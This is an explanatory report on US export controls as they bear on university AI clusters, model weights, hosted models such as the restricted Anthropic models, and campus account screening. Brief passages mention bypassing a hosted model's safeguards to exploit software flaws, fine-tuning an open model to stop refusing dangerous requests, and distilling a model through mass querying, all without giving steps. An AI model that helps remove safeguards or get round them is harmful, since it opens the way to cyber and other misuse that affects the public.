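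Some restrictions apply even within the United States. In May 2025 BIS warned that US persons may need a licence to support the training of an AI model if they know the model will be used for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence purposes for organisations in D:5 countries. That warning has no 12 million threshold. A research computing office that learns a guest is training a model for a Chinese intelligence unit should stop the job, even if it uses only one GPU.

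### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress may let BIS regulate remote access directly. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind most of the EAR, lets BIS control exports, reexports and in-country transfers, which is probably why BIS built the November rule around shipments of chips. The Remote Access Security Act would add remote access to the activities BIS can control, so BIS could regulate a login without tying the licence to a shipment.

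The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 to 22 in January 2026. It covers foreign persons who access a controlled item over a network from a different location. BIS would first have to write a regulation specifying which users and uses need a licence, because the bill itself wouldn't require one for any particular login.

That definition could cover far more campus users than the November rule does. Keeping a cluster's chips in Ohio would no longer put it outside the controls. Researchers on campus also use clusters over a network, so the definition, read literally, could cover a Chinese student in a dormitory half a mile from the machine room, because the student is not where the item is. BIS could exempt campus networks or small amounts of computing when it wrote the regulation, but universities would depend on it to do so.

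The Senate's text is narrower and would give BIS less power to regulate. For universities, the important differences between versions are who counts as a covered user, which items are covered, and how serious the risk must be before BIS can act. A law limited to large-scale AI training for foreign companies would affect almost no campus accounts. If the law instead covered any foreign person's access to a 3A090 chip, BIS could regulate most international students who use the cluster.

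The bill was not yet law on 4 December 2026, when Nanos and colleagues listed it among pending legislation. Until it becomes law, it creates no licence for an American university to apply for.

### A student logs in from Shanghai

Suppose the Ohio doctoral student spends the summer with family in Shanghai and logs in to train the protein-folding model. The job takes 2,000 GPU-hours, or about ten and a half days on eight H100s. The student sends commands and receives text, and the model stays on the cluster.

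The university needs no export licence when the student logs in from abroad. Under the advisory opinions, providing the computing power isn't an export, and the November rule doesn't cover a cluster whose chips never left the country. Even if the rule did cover such a cluster, it wouldn't apply here, because the student isn't a company or a university and eight H100s have a combined TPP of 126,640, about 1% of the threshold.

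Going abroad changes which files the student may open. Opening a confidential H100 design file in Shanghai is an ordinary export to China, so the exclusion for deemed exports no longer applies. The student can keep using the GPUs, but before the trip the university should check which folders the account can read and remove its access to any that hold controlled files.

Under the House's version of the Remote Access Security Act, BIS could require a licence for the training job, because the student is a foreign person using a controlled chip through a network. The requirement wouldn't apply to an American classmate running the same job from the same flat. The November rule doesn't distinguish between the two students, because it depends on where an organisation is headquartered. The Senate's narrower text would allow a licence requirement for the student only if its definitions still covered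 an individual doing ordinary research. Neither version would change anything for the student until BIS issued a regulation.

### A co-author in Shanghai has a guest account

The student's co-author is a professor at a university in Shanghai and has a guest account on the Ohio cluster. The professor uses 16 H100s to test the same model. The computing power is still a service, and the cluster is still in the United States, so the university again needs no licence for the job.

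Because the professor works for an organisation headquartered in China, the professor's 16 chips would probably count as computing power supplied to a covered entity if the cluster were in Munich. One account would use about 2% of the threshold, and the university would pass it with the forty-eighth account of that size, assuming it has to add its guests from Chinese organisations together and they can all use their chips at once. The university would need to record each guest's employer and GPU limit to know how close it was.

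The employer matters in Ohio too if it is on the Entity List. The computing power would still not be an item subject to the EAR, but unpublished software that the professor downloads could be, and may need a licence. The Ohio university could keep the account open and limit it to public software and a project folder whose contents the group intends to publish. It should block the account's access to shared folders that hold vendor documents or other groups' unpublished code, since the professor could copy those files to Shanghai.

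The House's text would let BIS require a licence for the professor's jobs as well as for the downloads. BIS would have a stronger reason to regulate the professor than the student, and a narrower law would be more likely to cover the professor, because the professor's employer is a Chinese institution that could direct the work. If the Senate's version became law and BIS applied it only to Chinese organisations, the professor's guest account could need a licence even if the student used the same machines from the same city without one.

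## When are model weights and technical data controlled?

Universities do not need an export licence to share most of the model weights they train or download, but they may need one to share a sponsor's technical data. BIS created a classification for model weights, ECCN 4E091, in January 2025, never enforced it and removed it in November 2026. Whether weights need a licence now depends on whether the university publishes them, who receives them and what the recipient will do with them. The difficult case is a model trained on a sponsor's controlled data, because the model may reproduce that data.

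### ECCN 4E091

In the AI Diffusion Rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security required a licence to send a model's weights to any other country if the developer had not published them and had used more than 10^26 computational operations to train the model. The Bureau controlled weights because someone who knows a model's architecture still can't run it without them, and producing them for the most advanced models takes thousands of advanced chips and several months.

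BIS planned to review every application under a presumption of denial. It reasoned that a single leak could give a terrorist group permanent use of a model, and that nobody could easily stop copies from spreading. It chose training computation as a stand-in for a model's abilities because developers set the amount in advance and more computation generally produces a better model. BIS conceded that better measures might emerge.

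The threshold of 10^26 operations was far above what ordinary campus work uses. The Ohio student's 2,000 GPU-hours on H100s come to at most about 7 × 10^21 operations, less than a ten-thousandth of the threshold.

The rule also covered some weights produced abroad. If a company in Munich had trained a closed model of that size on chips made with American technology, the weights would have needed a licence. A licence exception applied to organisations headquartered in the United States and 18 allied places, including Germany, Japan and Taiwan. If they met security conditions, they could receive weights without a licence almost anywhere except Macau and the D:5 countries.

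BIS excluded open-weight models from the controls entirely. According to its *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework* (2025), closed models less powerful than the best open-weight model were also exempt. In January 2025, BIS knew of no open model trained above the threshold and judged the best open models weaker than the best closed ones. The policy on open models is still in dispute. In the summer of 2026, ComplexDiscovery reported, 77 companies and organisations signed a letter asking Washington not to impose broad or premature restrictions on open weights.

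BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to decide for themselves how much risk to take. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the head of Congress's audit office whether the press release announcing the change was a "rule", which could have made it subject to congressional review. The November 2026 rule removed 4E091, the entry for model weights, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

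### What still applies to weights

Most model weights stop being subject to the EAR once they are published. Section 734.7 of the regulations generally excludes information and software made available to the public without restrictions on further distribution. If the Ohio student puts the protein-folding model on a public download site, a researcher in Beijing or an organisation on the Entity List can download it. Before publication, the fundamental research exclusion can cover the weights if the group intends to publish them.

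Some groups call a model open but release its weights only to people who apply, and forbid them to pass copies on. Those weights probably don't count as "published" under § 734.7. A university that wants the protection of publication should let anyone download and redistribute the weights.

Unpublished weights can be subject to the EAR like any other unpublished file. Now that 4E091 is gone, most of them are probably EAR99, unless they contain technology that BIS controls under another entry. If a protein-folding model is EAR99, the student could send its unpublished weights to an ordinary university in China without a licence. Sending them to a listed university would usually require a licence, as would sending them to a recipient that the student knows will use them for a weapons programme or for Chinese military intelligence.

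BIS can also restrict the help people give. Its May 2025 policy statement, which is separate from the AI Diffusion Rule, warned about training models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The law firm Baker McKenzie advises data-centre operators to keep consulting the statement when they take on clients. A professor who knowingly trains such a model for a Chinese intelligence unit can't make that help lawful by publishing the weights afterwards.

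### The 2026 letter to Anthropic

The Commerce Department used a different power to restrict two models from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Mythos 5 was Anthropic's most powerful model, and Fable 5 was a weaker version on general release. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed a letter requiring Anthropic to get a licence before it exported, reexported or transferred either model.

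According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the licence requirement covered every foreign person worldwide, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. BIS imposed it through an "is informed" letter, which can tell one company that it needs a licence for a particular transaction. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without the public comment that normally accompanies a new rule.

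The letter cited two legal grounds. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR allows BIS to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The government was concerned that someone could bypass Fable 5's safeguards and use it to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic disputed how serious this was. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company says other public models could find the same minor vulnerabilities without any bypass. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the decision rested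 on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said no review by other departments was required.

Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm and had about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). It couldn't separate foreign users from American ones in that time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including university users of any citizenship. Anthropic's other models kept working, and the letter didn't affect open models that researchers ran on a campus cluster.

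Commerce partly relaxed the requirement on 26 June. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic could now supply Mythos 5 to more than 100 US institutions on an approved list and to "their foreign national employees". At a university on such a list, foreign postdocs would normally have counted as employees, but a foreign undergraduate without a campus job would not, so two people in the same laboratory could have had different rights to the same model.

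The restrictions ended on 30 June. Under a third letter, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic no longer needed a licence for either model, even for deemed exports. DW reported that Anthropic agreed in return to detect and address security risks proactively, among other things. Bove (2026) wrote in Fortune that Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

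### Is using a hosted model an export?

A hosted model runs on its provider's computers, and users send it prompts over the internet. When a student in Shanghai asks Fable 5 a question, the weights stay on those computers. Even if BIS had enforced 4E091, it wouldn't clearly have covered this kind of access, because it controlled the movement of weights. Commerce had to treat access to the model as a release of the model, and lawyers disagree about whether it can.

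*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, argues that access is probably not a release, because the user sees an answer but never the weights, architecture or source code. BIS explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that merely having potential access to technology isn't one either. Mayer Brown adds that BIS still keeps its 2009, 2011 and 2014 opinions on cloud computing on its website. Congress is also considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would be largely unnecessary if BIS already had power over remote access.

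The government's best reply may be distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. If enough answers can reproduce much of a model's ability, selling answers resembles handing over the model. The Harvard Law Review essay responds with an analogy to software. The deemed export rule excludes object code, even though a skilled programmer can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

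That analogy works well for an ordinary user who sends a few hundred prompts. It works less well for an organised group with thousands of accounts, but BIS could apply a licence requirement to that group without covering every foreign person who asks the model for help with an essay.

The essay also discusses law professor Alan Rozenshtein's suggestion that a single answer from a model could be controlled technology if it contained the information needed to make a controlled item, such as a missile part. The user plainly receives the answer, so it wouldn't matter whether the model itself had been released. But the letter to Anthropic restricted the models as a whole and didn't identify any controlled item that their answers would help to make.

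The letter's scope is also hard to reconcile with its legal grounds. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give some factual support to a finding about foreign military intelligence. But it calls a worldwide requirement based on that finding unprecedented, because the provision names particular countries, whereas the letter applied equally to a Canadian nurse. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo, four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process for controlling emerging technology, and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same abilities.

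Lawfare, a publication on national security law, called the order's legal framework at least plausible on its face, because the EAR cover intangible technology and BIS can impose licence requirements by letter. Those powers explain how Commerce could act so fast, but they don't show that a model's answer to a prompt releases the technology behind it.

The treatment of published software also creates a difficulty for the government. If every answer releases the model, Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people before the letter arrived, which looks much like publication. If an answer doesn't release the model, most users never received an export.

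On the current text, ordinary use of a hosted model is probably not an export, but no court has confirmed this. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a note from Legion's lawyers at Spencer Fane. BIS also hasn't given up its power to restrict models. At the same House hearing, S&P Global reported, Kessler warned that BIS could use it against a company that bypassed the voluntary process for showing new models to the government before release.

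A university that only uses a hosted model did not need to apply for a licence in June, because the requirement fell on Anthropic. This changes if a company gives a research group a closed model's weights to study. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, access to the weights is probably a release of technology. A foreign student who copies the file may therefore receive a deemed export, while a student who only types prompts does not. Most such weights are probably EAR99 today, so the student would seldom need a licence, but a letter like the one sent to Anthropic could change that immediately.

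### Technical data from a sponsor

Sponsors often supply drawings, test results or process records along with funding. If these are controlled, the university has to protect them as soon as it receives them.

The ITAR usually control more of a sponsor's files than the EAR do. Under the ITAR, "technical data" includes information required to design, make, operate, repair, test, maintain or modify a military item, so a single page on repairing a fighter's radar can qualify. Technical data excludes general scientific principles commonly taught in colleges and information in the public domain.

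A sponsor's line of business doesn't determine whether its data are controlled. A civilian engine maker's casting records may be controlled, for example, while weather readings from an Air Force base may be free of controls. The university should ask the sponsor for the ECCN or ITAR category in writing before it accepts the files. Otherwise, it may find out whether the data are controlled only after they are on shared storage.

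A contract can also bring a project's results under the controls, because the fundamental research exclusion no longer applies if the researchers need the sponsor's approval to publish. A professor's informal promise to keep the findings confidential may have the same effect.

Many defence contracts include DFARS 252.204-7000, a clause that bars the release of unclassified information about the project unless the contracting officer approves it or an exception applies. One exception covers work that the government has agreed in writing is fundamental research. A university that wants foreign students on the project should get that agreement before signing the contract.

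Results that lose the exclusion become subject to the EAR, and the university then has to classify them to find out whether they need a licence. Unpublished findings about crop disease would probably be EAR99, the catch-all class, so a Chinese student could keep working on them. The ITAR have no equivalent class. If the results are technical data under the ITAR, the university generally needs State Department authorisation to show them to any foreign person, and the department's policy is to refuse it for Chinese nationals.

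### When encrypted storage is not an export

Universities often keep backups with commercial cloud companies, whose servers may be abroad. Under § 734.18 of the EAR, sending or storing controlled technology or software in encrypted form is not an export if four conditions hold:

- The data are unclassified.
- The encryption is end-to-end, so the data stay encrypted between the sender and the intended recipient, and nobody else gets the means to decrypt them.
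- The encryption meets the US government standard FIPS 140-2 or its successors, with suitable key management, or is at least as effective.
- Nobody intentionally stores the data in a D:5 country or Russia.

The university can therefore encrypt a sponsor's drawings on its own workstation, upload them to a server in Ireland and keep the key, so that the cloud company can't read them. If the company encrypts the disk and also holds the key, the storage doesn't qualify, even if the company advertises it as encrypted.

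Giving someone the password or key to a file can require the same authorisation as sending the file itself. For example, a researcher needs that authorisation to email the password to a colleague in Shanghai if the researcher knows that the colleague will open the file. The ITAR have had a similar provision since March 2020, with their own list of excluded countries.

This kind of encryption works well for backups and transfers but doesn't help much with training a model. A GPU normally has to work on decrypted data, which the system administrator may be able to read in memory or temporary files. This is one reason universities run controlled projects in secure computing areas instead of on the shared cluster.

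### Fine-tuning an open model on a sponsor's data

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new examples, which changes some or all of its weights. Suppose a civilian engine maker asks an Ohio laboratory to fine-tune an open language model to answer engineers' questions about casting turbine blades. The company supplies 40,000 pages of unpublished process records, some of which contain technology controlled under ECCN 9E003, which covers know-how for certain high-temperature blades. The contract lets the laboratory publish its methods after the company checks the draft for company data.

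The laboratory needs a licence before it shares the controlled records with the Ohio student from China or anyone else for whom the EAR require one. The fundamental research exclusion doesn't cover the records because they are an input to the research. The laboratory can store an encrypted backup abroad under the conditions above.

The laboratory can publish its training code if the code is a general tool for fine-tuning language models, but someone should read it first. A script that cleans the records might contain the permitted range of furnace temperatures, and a test file might quote whole paragraphs from a casting manual. The laboratory should replace those with invented values and examples.

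The original model's weights remain published. The laboratory should keep the fine-tuned weights private and protect them as it does the records. Language models can memorise passages from their training data, and this one is useful to the company because it can explain the casting process. Sending its weights to Beijing could therefore disclose that process.

The exclusion protects what the researchers find out, but it doesn't free controlled information that the sponsor gave them. Storing that information in the weights doesn't turn it into a finding, even though the weights are a result of the research and the contract lets the laboratory publish its methods. The laboratory could try to extract the records by prompting the model, but a failed attempt would only show that those particular prompts didn't work.

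Putting the model behind a chat page wouldn't solve the problem. Rozenshtein's theory about individual answers fits this model well, although it was a poor fit for the letter to Anthropic. If a foreign user learns from the model how to cast a controlled blade, the user has received the controlled technology, whether or not access to the model counts as an export. The same applies to a foreign student who tests the model in the laboratory.

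The laboratory can deliver the weights to the engine maker in Ohio, which already has the records, though the company must manage access by its own foreign staff. The laboratory must also delete or protect the checkpoints, the copies of the weights that a training program saves as it runs. These are often left in scratch storage, where one wrong permission setting could expose them to every user of the cluster. If the group wants a model it can release, it should fine-tune the original open weights on public engineering texts.

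The laboratory can publish the paper, including the training method, computing time and overall accuracy, as long as the paper and its sample questions and answers contain no controlled details. If the contract had given the company a veto, the laboratory would have to treat the draft as subject to the EAR until the company approved it without further restrictions.

Records from a fighter engine would probably be ITAR technical data. The laboratory would then have to keep the records and the fine-tuned model from any foreign person who lacked authorisation, including a Canadian postdoc who might have needed no licence to read records from a civilian engine. The laboratory could still publish general code and a paper on the method if the contract allowed it and neither contained technical data.

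## How much AI computing power do universities hold?

Universities hold enough AI chips for serious research but very few by the standards of AI companies. Seven large academic systems in the United States and Britain have the combined power of about 19,000 H100s, and a single machine in Texas accounts for more than half of it. China was reportedly renting about 35 times that total remotely in 2026. Controls on campus clusters can therefore affect almost none of the computing used to train the most powerful models. Fine-tuning an open model or training a specialised biology model takes far fewer chips, and many universities have enough.

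### The largest academic systems

The biggest university machine is Horizon, at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC) of the University of Texas at Austin, which opened to early users on 17 November 2026. TACC's *Horizon User Guide* (2026) lists 4,000 GB200 GPUs, a slightly faster variant of the B200, and a speed of 20 exaflops at 16 bits. (An exaflop is a billion billion operations per second.) That is 5,000 teraflops per chip, the rate with sparsity. Halving this for the legal calculation and multiplying by 16 bits gives a TPP of 40,000 per chip, or 160 million for the machine.

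Britain's largest AI supercomputer is Isambard-AI in Bristol, with 5,448 GH200s. Each combines a CPU with a GPU that calculates as fast as an H100. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer* gives its AI performance as over 21 exaflops, and McIntosh-Smith, Alam and Woods specify in *Isambard-AI* that this is the 8-bit figure. Multiplying it by 8 and halving it to remove the speedup from sparsity gives a TPP of 84 million, close to the 86 million from counting the chips.

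New York's universities share Empire AI, a consortium with two systems in Buffalo. Columbia University's *Empire AI* lists H100s and H200s in the older system, Alpha, and Empire AI's *Press Releases* list 288 Blackwell GPUs in the newer one, Beta. *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard* (John, 2026) reports that the institute, which studies natural and artificial intelligence, bought 424 H200s for its cluster. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same TPP.

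Each total below is the TPP per chip multiplied by the number of chips. The last column shows whether the whole machine exceeds 12 million TPP, the threshold in the remote access rule.

| System and operator | Date | Main AI chips | TPP (millions) | Above 12 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon, University of Texas at Austin, funded by the National Science Foundation | November 2026 | 4,000 GB200 | 160 | Yes |
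| Isambard-AI, University of Bristol, funded by the UK government | July 2025 | 5,448 GH200 | 86 | Yes |
| HiPerGator, University of Florida | October 2025 | 504 B200 | 18.1 | Yes |
| Empire AI Alpha and Beta, New York consortium | August 2026 | 144 H100, 48 H200, 288 GB200 | 14.6 | Yes, together |
| Kempner AI cluster, Harvard University | Spring 2026 | 144 A100, 384 H100, 424 H200 | 13.5 | Yes |
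| AI research GPUs, Princeton University | March 2024 | 300 H100 | 4.7 | No |
| Marlowe, Stanford University | January 2025 | 248 H100 | 3.9 | No |

The table leaves out some smaller chips, including the University of Florida's 600 L4s, which suit teaching and light work, and Harvard's 192 graphics-oriented RTX PRO 6000s. Princeton's figure is the oldest and comes from Princeton University's *AI at Princeton* (2024). The university's *Computing facilities* lists 668 GPUs in its largest shared cluster but doesn't give their types. Even if all of them were H100s, they would total only 10.6 million.

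Universities' own claims to rank first are less helpful. In October 2025 Florida announced what it called the fastest supercomputer in higher education. A month later, in *UT eclipses 5000 GPUs to increase dominance in open source AI* (2025), UT Austin claimed to have the most AI computing power in academia. In August 2026 New York's governor called Beta the country's most powerful academic research computer, according to UBNow's *Empire AI Beta, housed at UB, now fully online* (2026). Horizon has about 14 times Beta's TPP, although it wasn't yet open to researchers generally when the governor spoke.

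Most universities have much less than this. MeriTalk's *Purdue University powers next generation research with advanced GPU clusters* describes a more typical large campus, with 160 H100s in one system and 84 in another.

### Which clusters could reach the remote access threshold?

Five of the seven systems exceed the threshold in total, but four of those are in the United States, where the rule probably doesn't apply. That leaves Isambard-AI as the only system in the table for which the threshold is a practical question. (It is one for KAUST in Saudi Arabia too, whose supercomputer already comes with access conditions.)

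To pass the threshold, Bristol would probably have to supply covered organisations, such as Chinese companies, with 759 of Isambard-AI's chips at once, or 14% of them. This is unlikely, because time on the machine is allocated through calls that favour British national priorities. But companies can also use it, and chips supplied to a British start-up with a parent company in Shenzhen would count towards the total.

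Whether Empire AI exceeds the limit depends on whether Alpha and Beta count as one data centre. Beta alone has a TPP of 11.5 million, just under the limit, and adding Alpha takes the total over it. According to *Alpha + Beta hardware (fall 2025)* (Harrison, 2025), the two share login nodes, storage and a job scheduler. If they were in Munich, their operator would find it hard to argue for counting them separately.

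### How do universities compare with companies and with China?

*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites reports that China could be renting computing power equivalent to 670,000 H100 chips through the cloud. IAPS calculates that this would raise China's access to advanced AI computing by about 60%, which implies that China has the equivalent of roughly 1.1 million H100s from other sources.

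By the same measure, Horizon is equivalent to about 10,100 H100s, Florida's B200s to about 1,150 and Marlowe to 248. The seven academic systems total about 19,000, less than 3% of the reported Chinese rentals. The rental figure comes from press reports and could be badly wrong, but even a tenth of it would be more than three times the academic total.

Companies passed this scale some time ago. In 2024, Elon Musk's company xAI put 100,000 H100s into a single cluster in Memphis, with five times the computing power of all seven academic systems combined. Company clusters have grown since then.

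### Could a university train a frontier model?

Suppose Florida stopped all other work on about 500 of its B200s and used them to train one model. Each chip can do 2.25 × 10^15 operations per second at 16 bits. Chips spend part of their time waiting for data and for each other, so a realistic run achieves perhaps 40% of that. Stanford HAI's *Events & Updates* records 45% in a 24-hour test on 192 H100s. Thirty days is about 2.6 million seconds, so the run would perform:

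500 × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2.592 × 10^6 ≈ 1.2 × 10^24 operations

That is about enough to train a model that was good a few years ago. In 2023 Harvard University's *Kempner Institute adds ~400 H100 GPUs to its computing cluster* estimated that the institute could train the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama model in two and a half months, a training run that would also take roughly 10^24 operations.

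The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights if training it took 10^26 operations or more. Florida would need about seven years to perform that many operations. On the same assumptions, Stanford would need 32 years, Isambard-AI about 18 months and Horizon a little over nine months. To finish in 90 days, a company would need about 32,500 H100s.

Texas could therefore do it in principle, but only by closing a national facility to everyone else for most of a year. Schopf (2026), in *The Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), the NSF Leadership Class Computing Facility*, reports that the centre has about 40,000 users a year across 3,000 projects. Elise Porter, executive director of the Kempner Institute, says most institutions would have to stop all other work for months to run even one large academic project. A secret frontier training run on a campus cluster seems very unlikely,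 because everyone else waiting to use the cluster would notice.

### What can a campus cluster do without one?

Fine-tuning a model takes far less computing than training it from scratch. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of one). Fine-tuning an open model with 70 billion parameters on 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words, would therefore take 4.2 × 10^19 operations. At 40% utilisation, 32 H100s could do that in under an hour.

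A laboratory could use that hour of computing time to teach the model about crop diseases, and someone else could use it to train the model to stop refusing dangerous requests. The two jobs would look much the same in the scheduler's log.

A cluster can also run many copies of an open model at once. Producing a token takes about two operations per parameter. If Florida's B200s ran the same 70-billion-parameter model at 10% of their rated speed, they would produce about 800,000 tokens per second, enough for 16,000 copies working at 50 tokens per second each.

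Running many copies of a model matters most in cyber security, where each copy can search a different program for flaws. According to IAPS, the Senate's version of the Remote Access Security Act lists offensive cyber operations among the possible misuses of rented computing power. The same computing power is useful for defence. Researchers using Isambard-AI, for instance, are studying how easily somebody can corrupt an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself. Agents already run on campus clusters. Since May 2026, TACC has warned users that they are responsible for any process an AI tool starts on its machines, and that the computing time comes out of their allocation.

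Specialised biology models can be small. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Florida's B200s could exceed the lower threshold in two and a half days.

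Academic projects are already approaching the old reporting threshold for biology. In September 2026 Stanford reserved up to 192 H100s for a week so that a team could train a "virtual cell", a model of how cells behave. At 40% utilisation, a full week on all of them would come to about 4.6 × 10^22 operations, nearly half that threshold. The size of such a run is a poor measure of its danger. Most biological models are for medicine or basic science, and the risk depends on which organisms the data cover and what the model can predict or design. A computing threshold low enough to include the worrying projects would also include many ordinary ones.

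### How much computing power does one researcher get?

A cluster's total GPU count is a poor guide to what an individual researcher can use. Before Horizon, TACC had about 1,000 GPUs, or one for every 40 users. When Beta opened, more than 300 projects were queued for its 288 GPUs.

Stanford's Marlowe delivered 3 million GPU-hours in its first 22 months, about three-quarters of what its chips could have supplied by running nonstop. About 200 research groups have used it, so the average group received about 15,000 GPU-hours, roughly the output of one H100 running nonstop for that period. Usage varied widely between groups, since a few reserved 192 chips at a time and many probably ran short experiments.

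NVIDIA's *Stanford's DGX SuperPOD Marlowe Helps Researchers Scale AI and Data-Driven Discovery* puts Stanford's total computing at more than 18 million GPU-hours a year, of which Marlowe provides only about 9%. Some of the other GPUs are older and weaker, so Marlowe's share of the computing power is probably higher. Still, a rule that covered only the flagship cluster would miss most of Stanford's GPU-hours.

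In 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academics at 35 institutions about the hardware they could get, then measured how long it would take to train models on it. Their paper, *$100K or 100 Days*, found that four GPUs could reproduce Pythia-1B, a small language model, in 18 days, whereas its developers had used 64 GPUs for three days. The survey predates Horizon, Beta and Harvard's H200s, so it is now better evidence of how academics manage with few chips than of how many they have.

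### Cloud credits and rented chips

Researchers who can't get enough computing time on campus can rent chips from a commercial cloud company. They may pay with grant money or use credits, which are free computing time that the company donates. The NAIRR pilot, a US government programme that gives researchers access to AI resources, offers cloud credits and time on university machines such as Purdue's.

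If an H100 costs $3 an hour to rent, the Ohio student's 2,000 GPU-hours come to $6,000. A professor could charge that to a grant without asking the research computing office, and the job wouldn't appear in the university's scheduler log. The cloud company would know which account used the chips and who paid, but it probably wouldn't know the student's citizenship or what the model was for.

Cloud services also differ in how much the customer controls. With infrastructure as a service, the customer rents machines and installs the software, much as on a campus cluster. With platform as a service, the customer can upload data and train a model with the provider's tools. IAPS points out that the Senate bill covers only the first kind, and recommends adding the second because a customer can train a model either way. Without that change, a foreign user barred from renting machines could fine-tune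 the same model on a managed platform.

### Which AI risks pass through campus clusters?

Campus clusters account for almost none of the risk that depends on training a frontier model. Including the reported rentals, China would have access to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, more than 90 times the combined total of the seven academic systems. Even if universities blocked every Chinese user, China's ability to train such models would hardly change. Horizon is the only possible exception among the American systems, and the National Science Foundation could address that risk through the terms of one grant.

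Campus clusters matter more for misuse that needs between eight and a few hundred chips, such as removing an open model's safeguards or training a specialised biological model. The share of such misuse that runs on campus clusters can't be sensibly estimated, because nobody publishes a count of these projects by where they run. Universities have an unusual mix of free computing time, specialist knowledge and sensitive data, which could make a campus cluster attractive to someone who lacks all three.

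Checks on campus clusters would mostly stop people who can't get computing power elsewhere. If a university turned a biologist away, the biologist could rent eight H100s from a cloud company for a week for about $4,000, at $3 an hour each. For work of that size, a campus check would do little unless cloud companies ran similar checks.

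## How do universities decide who may run what?

Universities check most people once, when they ask for an account, and then rely on a professor to know what the account is for. If a project involves controlled data, the export control office also reviews and approves it, names everyone who may take part, and usually moves the work to a separate system. Staff can see how many chips an account uses and for how long, but they rarely learn why.

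### Getting an account

A researcher first has to show a connection to the university. At the University of Florida, which owns the HiPerGator cluster, staff confirm that the university employs a faculty member before creating an account, according to the university's *Get Started*. Everyone else needs a faculty sponsor. The university's *Accounts* page says professors can sponsor students, postdocs and research collaborators, and that the collaborators need no other tie to Florida.

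The professor who sponsors a guest knows the guest and the project better than anyone else at the university. But few professors are experts in export control, and one who wants help with a paper has a reason to approve the guest. Brigham Young University's *Acceptable Usage Policy* requires a second approval, from the department chair, for outside collaborators. That probably helps catch invented collaborations, but a chair is unlikely to know who pays the guest's salary.

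Florida's research computing office doesn't manage passwords. Users sign in with a Florida login or through federated login, in which one institution relies on another to confirm a user's identity. The office therefore doesn't have to check the identity of a guest from, say, Toronto. But Toronto also controls when the guest's login stops working, so if it is slow to cancel a former employee's login, Florida will go on accepting it.

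The University of Florida forbids users to share accounts and requires multi-factor authentication, such as a code on a phone. This helps keep out someone with a stolen password, but it is less effective against deliberate sharing because a student can pass on the code too. Florida State University also bans sharing, except for laboratory accounts that its computing staff create and their director approves. The log for such an account shows which laboratory ran a job but may not show which member did. The University of Utah counts unauthorised access to computing among the ways foreign institutions divert American research, so a shared password can be a research security problem even if nobody accesses a controlled file.

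### Screening against government lists

In restricted-party screening, the export control or research security office compares names with US government lists, including the Entity List. One university's *Screening Procedures Matrix 2026* (2026) describes the process for visiting scholars in science and engineering. Screeners receive a résumé and any visa paperwork. They check the visitor, the visitor's supervisor, employers and associated universities, and any accompanying spouse or children. If a name matches, they discuss it with the host before a final decision.

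A remote guest may never go through this process, because someone who isn't travelling doesn't need a visa. The Ohio student's co-author in Shanghai could get an account with a name, an email address and a willing sponsor, unless the computing office sends the names of its guests to the export office. Purdue University's *High Performance Computing (HPC) Security (S-33)* (2026), the university's first standard on the subject, requires anyone without a Purdue appointment to request privileges, and the university screens them at that point.

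Screening has other weaknesses. A common Chinese name written in Latin letters can match many people, and a listed university's research institute may use a name that isn't on any list. Results can also go out of date. A guest who passes in January may join a listed institute in June, and the sponsor will probably hear about it long before the export office does.

Purdue also restricts access by location. Users may not log in from a "Foreign Adversary Nation" without approval from both the export control office and an intellectual property officer, and administrators must block internet addresses from restricted countries where technically feasible. Purdue defines the term in a separate policy, which presumably covers China, since the Commerce Department's list of foreign adversaries does. In that case, if the Ohio student were at Purdue, logging in from Shanghai over the summer would require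 both approvals, even though US law wouldn't normally require a licence. The student could get round the address block with a VPN, which makes a connection appear to come from another country, so Purdue still depends on users to report where they are.

### Terms of use

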